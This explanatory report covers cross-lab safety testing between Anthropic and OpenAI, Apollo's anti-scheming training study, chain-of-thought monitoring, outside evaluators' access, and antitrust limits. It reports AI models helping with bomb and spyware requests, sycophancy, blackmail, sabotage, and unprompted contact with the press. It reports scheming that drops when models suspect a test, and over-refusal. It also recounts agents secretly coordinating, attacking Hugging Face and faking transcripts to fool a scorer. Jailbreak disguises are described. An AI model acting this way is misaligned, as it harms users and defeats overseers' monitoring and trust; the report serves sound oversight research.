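Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly, while o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer.

In the largest test, a version of Claude played the user. Starting from 250 written instructions, it invented situations and held long conversations with each model. Another copy of Claude graded the results, usually without being told which model it was grading. The main scores are averages over about 1,250 conversations. Because the choice of situations was fairly arbitrary, Bowman and colleagues treat only clear differences between models as meaningful.

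The models differed most clearly in how they handled misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users with requests about drugs, bombs, spyware and terrorist attacks, often after a simple direct request. Opus 4 helped with some of the same requests, but usually only when given a more elaborate pretext. Sonnet 4 and o3 were the most cautious. o3's caution led it to refuse harmless requests in only about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

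Bowman and colleagues also looked for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. At worst, a model first questioned a user's apparent delusions, then began to encourage them after a few turns. They saw some sycophancy in every model and thought all but o3 struggled with it. Yet they also describe a conversation in which o3 accepted a simulated cancer patient's claims about being poisoned by an oncologist and about a growing conspiracy of murders and organised crime. A model can do well on average and still have conversations like this one, which matters if even a few real users hold such beliefs.

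In some tests the models acted on their own. GPT-4.1 was put in charge of a city's water supply during a drought and found that luxury hotels were getting far more water than the slums. When managers tried to restore the old distribution, it emailed reporters. All the models occasionally did something like this. Nobody had told GPT-4.1 to contact the press, but the simulation had stressed its autonomy and pointed it to a file of press contacts. The result therefore shows what a model can do under strong prompting, but not how often a deployed model would do it.

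Overall, Bowman and colleagues judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as their own models, where "aligned" roughly means behaving as the developer and users intend. They were more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Their praise is more credible than their criticism because a company has little commercial reason to praise a rival's product.

### OpenAI's tests of Claude

OpenAI tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in four areas, including whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. In a simple version of this test, OpenAI hid a password in the instructions and tried to make the model reveal it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly.

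The models had more trouble with jailbreaks. OpenAI asked them 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises, such as a translation or a code. Claude was most vulnerable to a very simple disguise, asking how people *used to* do something harmful. Claude scored slightly worse overall than o3 and o4-mini. But OpenAI's staff read the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from the automatic grader, which often marked a polite refusal as a failure, so the scores alone would have misled them about a competitor's model.

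In another test the models had to act as mathematics tutors and guide students without giving them the answer. Far-fetched stories, such as an award for "Tutor of the Month", fooled none of the models. A calm claim to be a fellow tutor evaluating the model's teaching was the most successful attempt and fooled all but one.

The companies' models differed most in how they handled uncertainty. When OpenAI asked factual questions without letting the models search the web, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of them. On one of the two tests, OpenAI's models nearly always answered, so they gave more correct answers but also many more false ones. The ratio of correct to false answers on that test was about the same for o3 and the Claude models.

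Whether it is safer for a model to answer few questions or many depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with the good a correct one does. Suppose two models each get half of their answers right, but out of 100 questions one answers 30 and the other 90. The first gives 15 correct and 15 false answers, and the second gives 45 of each. If a false answer does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, the cautious model scores −15 and the other −45. If it does half as much harm, the cautious model scores 7.5 and the other 22.5. A doctor and a quiz player would choose differently, so labs running a joint test still have to decide how to weigh false answers against correct ones.

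The last subject was scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people it serves. OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research had designed 13 scenarios that reward dishonesty. In one, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a powerful tool, and then finds that the tool would produce a much better result. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and there was almost no difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Letting a model reason first did not reliably help, since Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it.

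### How far the results can be compared

Both companies warned against exact comparisons between their models. The table shows why, test by test.

| Test | Run by | Main result | Why the comparison is uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional chances to blackmail someone | Anthropic | o3 did so in 9% of runs, o4-mini in 1% | Anthropic had to change the scenarios for these two models |
| Sabotage hidden from a monitor | Anthropic | Claude succeeded much more often | The set-up discarded hidden reasoning between turns, which may have handicapped OpenAI's reasoning models |
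| Developer's instructions against the user's | OpenAI | Claude did slightly better than o3 | OpenAI's testers had found the prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models |
| Factual questions without web search | OpenAI | Claude refused up to 70% | Some models expect to be able to search |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates | OpenAI and Apollo had developed most scenarios against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models |

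A lab that brings tests developed on its own model can make a rival's model look safer than it is. Suppose two models are equally safe and each fails 5% of 1,000 prompts, independently of the other. If the first lab keeps only the 50 prompts its own model failed, that model will fail all of them, while the rival's will fail about two or three. Real models share many weaknesses, so the actual distortion is smaller, but it still favors the rival. Labs could reduce it by exchanging tests in advance and including an equal number developed on each side's models.

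Models can make errors when they are tested with software built for another lab's models. Anthropic had built its software for Claude, and when OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had to use tools through it, they made clear errors in about 6% of all conversations. Often a model said it was using a tool and then stopped before doing so. Bowman and colleagues think this made the results of their tests for deception and self-preservation less clear but had little effect on those for misuse and sycophancy. OpenAI concluded that shared testing software would make future rounds easier, and said government institutes in the US and Britain could help standardise it.

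The more serious limit is that OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models that were already public. The results came too late to influence the release of those models, and the exercise did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in early August. Anthropic also could not run tests that required reading the OpenAI models' private reasoning. To get this kind of outside check before a release, a lab would have to trust its rival with an unreleased model.

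The companies learned useful but not dramatic things about their own models. OpenAI found that Anthropic's results mostly agreed with its existing priorities, including misuse and sycophancy, and confirmed that OpenAI's reasoning models did comparatively well. It also valued scenarios it would not have thought of, such as those about whistleblowing. Anthropic received new evidence about jailbreaks and instruction-following, and found ways to improve its tests. Both companies then described newer models that did better, but neither showed that the exchange caused the improvement. GPT-5 came out only about a month after the tests ended, which left little time for major changes.

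Bowman and colleagues expect such closely coordinated projects to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because these take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. They see more promise in publishing the tests so that any lab or outside group can run them.

### The dispute over access and the second round

While the two companies were preparing their reports, they disagreed about ordinary commercial access to Claude. According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), Anthropic announced on 1 August 2025 that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude's API. Anthropic said that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms of service by using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that its use was standard in the industry and was for benchmarking and safety.

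When Anthropic blocked OpenAI from accessing Claude models over an alleged contract breach, it promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations (The Decoder, *anthropic blocks openai from accessing claude models over alleged contract breach*). The joint tests had already ended, and both reports came out 26 days later, so the dispute did not stop the project.

However, the exception for safety is hard to define. *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had compared Claude with its own models on coding and creative writing, and also on how they handled material about self-harm and defamation. A lab could use the same answers about self-harm to study a danger or to improve a competing product. If the company that grants access also decides which purpose its rival has, it can end a safety test whenever relations turn bad.

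A contract could prevent this, but the one the companies discussed in 2026 excluded unreleased models, so it would have left the main weakness of the first round in place. News outlets disagree on how far the talks got. The original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, says the companies had been close to a deal. A Chinese summary of it, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, places the discussions between the companies and their lawyers earlier in the year. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, treats the talks as still under way in late September, whereas Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, claims that the deal fell through at the contract stage. Ehsan's account, from an investment site, has no independent confirmation. No outlet has since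 reported a signed agreement.

A larger group might succeed where two rivals did not. An OpenAI spokesperson said in September 2026 that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google since July, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. The Information reported that the three companies hoped to launch their own body by early 2027. If that body wrote common tests and ran them on the same software, much of the unevenness in the table above would disappear.

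A lab can test its rivals' public models on its own. In summer 2026 Anthropic ran simulations on models from six developers, including xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, to see whether the models would act against their users' interests. Researchers can also work together without involving every company whose models they study. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI developer, wrote more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between two principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often chose differently, and Anthropic hopes the disagreements will help developers find contradictions in the written rules they give their models. Such projects avoid long negotiations, but the tester has to accept whatever filters the other company uses.

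### Apollo Research and OpenAI

A safety group can sometimes get more access to a lab than a competitor can, because the group has no product to improve. Apollo had already helped to arrange the exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI, and in September 2025 it published a larger project with OpenAI. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues) examines whether training can make models scheme less.

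Apollo contributed its experience in testing for scheming, and OpenAI contributed the models and the training. The researchers could also read the models' private reasoning, which Anthropic could not do in its tests of the same models. OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini with deliberative alignment, giving them written principles against deception and teaching them to reason about these principles before acting.

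The researchers then measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They used 26 evaluations that differed from the training material, because a model might pass similar ones just by recognising the examples.

| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer in both models. At its new rate, o3 would still act covertly about four times in 1,000 such situations.

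The researchers say the real improvement may be smaller, because part of the fall may come from models that behave well because they think someone is watching. In their reasoning, the models often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers made a model more aware of this, it acted covertly less often, and when they made it less aware, it did so more often. OpenAI had met the same problem in its tests of Claude, when Opus 4 suspected that a supervisor's request was a test of its decisions under pressure.

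The project also depended on reasoning that people could read, and the researchers warned that this would become less reliable as models moved away from ordinary English. They did not study a model that already has hidden goals and deliberately deceives its trainers, the case that worries many safety researchers most.

Even so, the joint work was more useful than either side's work alone would have been. If OpenAI had published the fall from 13% to 0.4% without the tests for awareness, the result would have looked like a nearly complete solution. Apollo could not have trained o3 itself. After the attack on Hugging Face, Apollo signed a further agreement with OpenAI that gives Apollo access to training data and some unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is closer to standing access for evaluators than to a joint project.

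### What a joint position can achieve

Researchers from competing labs can also publish a shared view of a danger. In July 2025 Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several safety groups, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A chain of thought is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem. The paper argues that people or other AI systems can read this text to catch a model that intends to misbehave, but that developers could easily lose this ability. For example, if training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to hide the reasoning and still misbehave. Future models might also reason in internal numbers that nobody can read.

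In the tests from that summer, when o3 planned to lie, it usually stated the plan openly. OpenAI found Opus 4 harder to interpret because it often avoided words associated with deception while acting deceptively. In one run, it planned to emphasise technical details "without directly admitting to config manipulation".

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well outsiders can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and deploy the model. The recommendation gives labs a common vocabulary and something specific to report. Employees who want to object to a change can also point to a position that colleagues and competitors share.

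But the paper commits only its authors, not their employers. No lab promised to abandon a technique that makes reasoning harder to read, and none faces a penalty for using one. By September 2026 the industry was debating recurrent depth, in which a model processes a question repeatedly before it answers. Mint notes that this can make models more capable but also harder to monitor. A lab that gives up such a technique while its rivals adopt it takes the whole competitive loss, as in the payoff table at the start. To bind labs, a joint position would need a measurable limit, someone to check compliance and a consequence for crossing the limit.

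### Pooled money and the choice of questions

Labs can also jointly fund research that others carry out. The Frontier Model Forum announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023, with more than $10 million from its four founding companies and from philanthropists, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The fund supports independent research on reducing the risks of frontier models. If grants averaged $400,000, the initial sum would pay for about 25 projects, a significant amount of funding for academic teams but very little money for the companies.

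Pooling the money makes researchers less dependent on any single company, so a grantee who finds a serious flaw in one lab's model can still hope for support from the others. Pooling offers less protection to someone whose findings embarrass all of them, for instance by showing that the whole industry tests its models too late. The Forum planned an advisory committee for the fund that included members from AI companies as well as independent experts, so the industry kept some influence over which projects received money.

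Critics object that whoever supplies the funding and access also influences which questions are studied, even if nobody interferes with the results. The projects described here partly support this objection. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, but neither examined how the other decides whether a model is safe to release or how well it protects its model weights. Apollo and OpenAI studied whether a method OpenAI had developed could reduce scheming. An outside group without a partner might have asked whether a company should deploy scheming models at all.

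The published findings seem less biased than the choice of what to study. Anthropic reported that a competitor's model did as well as its own or better, OpenAI corrected a score that had made Claude look worse, and the Apollo project gave readers good reasons to doubt its own headline result. However, these are the projects that all the partners agreed to publish. Nobody outside the labs knows how many proposals the labs turned down or how many researchers never submitted one.

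Some questions can't be answered without labs' help, so refusing all of it would not solve the problem. No outsider could have retrained o3 or read its private reasoning without OpenAI's consent. It makes more sense for labs to supply access without choosing the questions. Researchers could publish their question and methods before a lab agrees to take part, and keep the right to publish whatever they find. The AI Safety Fund could let people with no ties to its donors choose the projects, and set aside part of its money for studies of the companies' own decisions. Labs could also publish how many requests for research access they refuse each year, with a general reason for each.

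## Giving outside safety groups access and the right to report

In joint research, a lab and a safety group work on a question together. A third-party evaluator judges the lab's models or safety practices, so the lab may want to limit what the evaluator sees and what it tells others. If the two sides don't agree on terms before the evaluator finds something embarrassing, the lab has most of the bargaining power because it controls the evidence.

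### Terms to settle before the work begins

Evaluators have often tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the lab's own staff are using it, and it may behave better when it recognises a test. An access agreement should therefore cover unreleased models and checkpoints (versions saved during training).

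**Internal records and staff.** An evaluator needs logs of a model's actions and the private reasoning behind them to find out why it misbehaved. In October 2026, METR proposed that evaluators should ideally have code and infrastructure access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Conversations with staff also matter because a log may not show, for example, that engineers had switched off a monitor for a week.

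**Time.** The period should start on the day the evaluator's access actually works, or technical delays will use it up.

An evaluator has to keep trade secrets and security details private, but its agreement with the lab should name the people the evaluator may warn if it discovers an urgent danger.

**Payment.** A lab that pays its evaluator can hire a more lenient one next time. If the lab doesn't pay, evaluators need another source of money, and many are small non-profits. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

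Labs usually want to read a report before publication and remove confidential passages. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix the problems they find before publication. This period should have a fixed end, as in joint tests. The evaluator should also be free to say whether the deletions weaken its case.

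A veto over releases would give a small private evaluator great power over a company, but a lab can easily ignore advice that nobody else sees. One compromise would require the lab's board to answer an objection in writing before the release and allow the evaluator to disclose publicly that it had objected.

### How METR's access has changed

METR began as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 before its release. The team did not have access to the final version of the model and could not fine-tune it. It said at the time that it would need both kinds of access to reliably judge the model's dangerous abilities. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* repeats this statement and describes METR's early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies as informal pilots. The companies gave METR some non-public access and free computing power, but it did not yet have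 "formal arrangements and access commitments" with any of them.

Early access later became more common. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. But evaluators can still have too little time. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had relatively little time to test o3 and o4-mini in 2025, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. A rushed test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers ran out of time.

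METR has since moved from testing models to checking companies' arguments about them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the full and redacted drafts of its report, which argued that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was very low. METR could therefore judge what Anthropic had removed as well as what it published.

In early 2026 METR examined several companies in a single exercise. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's private reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a single public report. The companies "approved what non-public information could be disclosed", according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR controlled the public report's wording, but a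 company could keep unfavorable non-public information out of it.

That exercise was not tied to any release, and METR intends to repeat it periodically. This works well when labs use their strongest models internally for months, but it also gives the evaluator no natural moment to object to a release.

### Agreements with government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute also test models before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes, then called AI safety institutes, as well as with METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. It gave outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 and the final launch candidates. OpenAI reports their findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves it considerable discretion over what the public learns.

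Blockchain News reports that OpenAI later renegotiated its agreement with the US Commerce Department, the American center's parent body, to let the government test models before release. The account does not give the terms. Early access does not by itself give an institute the right to publish its results or delay a release, so outsiders would need to know the agreements' terms on both.

A government institute has a clear advantage over a non-profit because it does not depend on the labs for money. But it still depends on them for access if the agreement is voluntary, and it may have diplomatic or commercial reasons to avoid embarrassing a large domestic company.

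### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to the most detailed public account of what an evaluator received from a lab. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms they worked under as well as their findings. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from the safety group Redwood Research, joined them under contract.

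On 29 July the investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used during training since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat were also out of scope, so the investigators could explain what the agents did but could not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped them.

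The original plan allowed two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice in August to fill gaps in the data, giving them six days in total. During the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI brought the total to about 1,300. Under the original plan, the investigators would have based their report on less than a quarter of these. They say the return visits led them to expand and revise it significantly.

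They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

#### What the investigators found

OpenAI had been running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. Its designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could send messages through a shared store of software packages.

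Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used this message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% took part. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

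The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, so they looked for ways to fake the record. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The investigators found faked commands, all of them small, obvious trials, in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total.

#### What they could not verify

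A transcript of one million tokens contains about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours, enough to read 3.6 million tokens, or perhaps one of the 1,300 transcripts.

The investigators therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on this same OpenAI model. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the attacking agents' point of view uncritically, and one of its early analyses missed a large amount of data. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

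Several other gaps remained:

- The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted them, but the investigators could not retrieve data from its systems themselves.
- Agents gained administrator rights over the package store by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. Agents could have altered the record in between, though the investigators thought this unlikely.
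- A sufficiently skilful fake might have left no trace in a transcript.
- The investigators could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They therefore could not test whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances.

These gaps matter more for some findings than for others. Missing a tenth of the activity would hardly change the conclusion that hundreds of agents cooperated, but a single missed case would refute the claim that no agent faked its record on a large scale.

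#### Who controlled the report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information. It allowed 30 of the more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the private version of the report, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They state at the top that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The agreement also let them tell readers in this statement if OpenAI had removed other important information, so the statement is more reassuring than silence.

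In a footnote, however, they admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. The admission is useful because this worry can influence evaluators even when they take no fee.

One reader of the LessWrong edition of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted a law that would compel access after serious incidents, similar to the access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates US transport accidents. METR's own proposal is milder. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's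 investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised and signed

An embedded evaluator has continuing access inside a lab, similar to an employee's. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. The White House Accord later that month added a voluntary commitment to outside auditors.

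Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

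Anthropic also discussed pilots with non-profits, which would pay their own way. By mid-October it had given six METR researchers employee-level access, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. This arrangement avoids the conflict of interest in the Accenture contract. But Anthropic acknowledges that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are still unsettled, so outsiders cannot tell from the term "employee-level" what METR may publish.

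OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records |
| Transluce, a non-profit lab | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |
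| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Training runs, to find and correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and both sides intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but OpenAI concedes that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. A second METR project, on monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope.

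Goodfire's role is closest to ordinary contract work. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. He also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

The rules on publication are unusually clear for Transluce and Apollo. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it has access to at least one. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the same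 committee, but the terms don't let it delay a release.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that evaluators could not read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and could talk only with approved employees. She told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees,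 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

That reply is fair for a first pilot, but it does not explain why OpenAI promised employee-like access before working out whether it could provide it. Apollo's four months inside are a large improvement on METR's six days. Still, these are fixed projects with limited questions, while an evaluator with employee-like access could pursue any problem it found.

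### Dependence on the lab's goodwill

The lab decides whether to invite an evaluator, what the evaluator can see and whether to invite it again. In Transluce's pilot, OpenAI must approve the staff and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Publishing the refusals can hurt OpenAI's reputation but imposes no other penalty.

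OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has agreed not to hide data merely because it looks bad. But an unflattering training log may also contain trade secrets, and Apollo would have trouble proving why OpenAI withheld it. Having a neutral person inspect the disputed log would solve this better than relying on OpenAI's promise.

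Evaluators also depend on employees' goodwill. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. According to CNBC, OpenAI said they had violated its policies on sensitive information and that close collaboration with independent groups remained a core part of its safety work. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies, warns that former colleagues have become afraid to speak.

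Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, the dismissals could harm evaluations, because employees who are unsure of the rules can protect themselves by telling evaluators as little as possible. Written rules about what staff may discuss would protect both OpenAI's secrets and the evaluators' access.

### Too few evaluators and the risk of leaks

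When METR's researchers joined Anthropic, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. METR also has to split its time between companies. In October and November 2026, it published two reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting and a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring.

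The monitoring test shows that a small team can still be useful. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. However, finding faults is easier than showing that none remain. Suppose evaluators only have time to examine a tenth of a lab's work, but they spot every serious fault in that tenth. Their chance of finding at least one fault is over 99% if the lab has 50 spread at random (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), but only 10% if it has one. A clean report from a small team is therefore weak evidence of safety.

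More evaluators would help, but each would be another person who could leak secrets or whose account an attacker could steal. The number of extra people matters less than what each person can copy. In the earlier example of 500 employees with a 92% chance of a leak, adding six equally reliable evaluators would raise that chance by only about a quarter of a percentage point. OpenAI's protocols require a secure on-site environment, and in Transluce's case OpenAI supplies the devices and screens the staff. These precautions reduce the risk without limiting the questions an evaluator may ask.

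Security is a weaker reason for keeping evaluators away from employees than for denying them a copy of the model weights, because a conversation in OpenAI's offices reveals much less. Internal messages are harder to share because they may contain customers' data and legal advice, but OpenAI could let evaluators search a set of safety-related channels.

### When an evaluator knows of a danger but may not speak

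Suppose Transluce finds that an internal-only model reliably deceives its supervisors. It can tell OpenAI and the board's committee, but its agreement bars it from publishing the result. If the committee does nothing, the public may never learn of the danger, even though the model could already be in use inside the company. This case is realistic because internal use is one of the main reasons to have embedded evaluators.

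Labs can reply that immediate publication would sometimes help attackers and that a board committee can act faster than public pressure. These points justify delaying publication, but not permanent silence about a danger the lab has failed to address.

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns affirms that its employees have the right to report to government agencies, including California's attorney general. Agreements with outside evaluators could explicitly include the same right, so that evaluators who discover an urgent danger can report it without risking a lawsuit. The agreements could also require the lab to publish the finding, or a summary without the dangerous details, after a fixed period.

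Apollo uses "meta-transparency" to mean an outside group's right to describe the limits it worked under. With that right, readers of an Apollo report will at least know that something is missing and how much it matters. But if Apollo could warn only that OpenAI had withheld important evidence, another lab would not know which fault to look for, and a regulator would not know whether to intervene.

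## Keeping cooperation within competition law

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) restricts what labs may agree on and what they may tell each other, though a lab can give an outside evaluator access without consulting its rivals. In 2024 Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law permits. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most kinds, but considers a joint decision to slow down much riskier.

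### Two tests for agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would ban most business contracts, so the Supreme Court applies it only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must show that separate companies reached an agreement and that the agreement was unreasonable. An unwritten understanding can count as an agreement. But companies that watch each other and act alike without any understanding between them do not violate Section 1.

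Some agreements between competitors are illegal *per se*, meaning courts condemn them without examining their effects. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Such agreements do good so rarely that courts don't look for exceptions, and good intentions are no defence.

Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, for instance by raising prices or slowing innovation. The companies can then explain how it benefits competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits. If both harms and benefits remain, the court weighs them.

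Two labs that design a safety test together would probably face the rule of reason. If they also agreed not to release a model before June, a court might treat that promise as a limit on output and condemn it per se. The law firm Holland & Knight considers the choice of legal standard decisive for agreements to slow AI development, and expects courts to pay close attention to the form of those agreements. A promise to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable is very different in form from a promise to slow down together.

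Labs cannot defend an agreement simply by arguing that safety matters more than competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a professional body banned competitive bidding because it feared low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the rule of reason considers only an agreement's effects on competition. Labs would therefore have to present a safety benefit in competitive terms, for example by showing that joint tests lead to better products.

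Labs that want to agree on how fast to develop models might find some help in a 1984 case about televised college football. The Supreme Court judged a limit on output under the rule of reason, instead of treating it as automatically illegal, because sports teams can't offer a contest without agreeing on some rules. But the college association still lost, and labs already sell models without such an agreement, so the Court's reasoning may not apply to them.

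A promise from one federal agency not to sue removes only part of the antitrust risk. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce antitrust law, and state attorneys general can sue too. Businesses and individuals bring most antitrust cases, and those who win can normally collect three times their losses.

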